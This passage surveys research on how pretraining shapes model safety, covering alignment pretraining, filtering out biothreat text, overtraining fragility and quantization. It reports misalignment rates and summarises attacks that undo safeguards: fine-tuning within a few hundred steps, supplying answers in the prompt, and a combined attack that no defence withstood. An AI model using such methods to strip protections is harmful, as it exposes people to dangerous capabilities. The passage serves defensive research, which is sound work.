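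Early exposure to a behaviour doesn't always make the final model more likely to show it, either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) increased the share of pretraining text about well-behaved AI systems. After identical post-training, its model gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained on unfiltered text. But a model that had seen more text about *badly* behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the baselines. The paper suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. This fits the poor result that Maini and colleagues got from using only the safest text.

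### Never learning something

Filtering training data can be a very durable way to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, or about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

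The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, and the models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, often fewer. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method applied late in training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

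Filtering keeps a model from learning something, so this result is only weak evidence that teaching a behaviour earlier helps. A filtered model has no safety behaviour to lose. It can gain the missing knowledge only through training, so the 10,000 steps measure how slowly it learns rather than how well it retains what it has learned. Quantization can't supply that knowledge, although Zhang and colleagues found that it can restore knowledge a model has unlearned.

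Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it successfully. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection against several attacks. But no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model on the subject and then supplied the answer along with the question.

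### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Longer pretraining gives a model more practice at its oldest abilities, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it made those abilities easier to damage in several small models. They took copies of OLMo-1B saved after different amounts of pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was better than the copy with 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was 2% to 3% worse on several tests and did about as well as a copy with 1.5 trillion.

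The saved copies came from one run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in length of training. To remove this difference, the researchers trained new models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added noise of the same size to each model. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning on mathematics, code or questions about social situations at a fixed learning rate also worsened these predictions more in models that had trained longer.

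With enough damage, models pretrained for longer ended up worse than models pretrained for less time. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 30 after a short run and 26 after a long one, where lower is better. If noise adds 2 to the first and 8 to the second, they become 32 and 34. The extra training lowered perplexity by 4, but noise then raised it by 8, so the model must have lost more than the extra training added, including some of what it could already do after the short run.

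In these experiments, fine-tuning, the latest stage, damages abilities learned in pretraining. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the newest learning always broke first. But perplexity is a single average, so the experiments don't show which parts of the pretraining knowledge were lost. Even if the whole model became more fragile, it may still have lost rare or difficult material before common, well-practised facts.

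The finding has limits. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, although it might appear later in larger models. The finding also seems to conflict with results from Achille and colleagues, whose image classifiers became less sensitive to small weight changes late in training. Greater sensitivity might help explain why Ji and colleagues' models rebounded more strongly after longer pretraining, since any new training would change them more.

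Researchers disagree about whether longer training also makes quantization more harmful. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that rounding a finished model's weights did more damage when the model had been trained on more data. But the learning rate normally falls towards the end of a run, so models trained for longer have often also been trained at a lower rate.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) puts more weight on the learning rate. With the rest of the training recipe fixed, higher rates led to smaller quantization errors. The rate at any one moment didn't fully explain the error, so the whole schedule seems to matter. If this is right, developers may be able to pretrain a model for longer without making it harder to compress, provided they choose the schedule with compression in mind.
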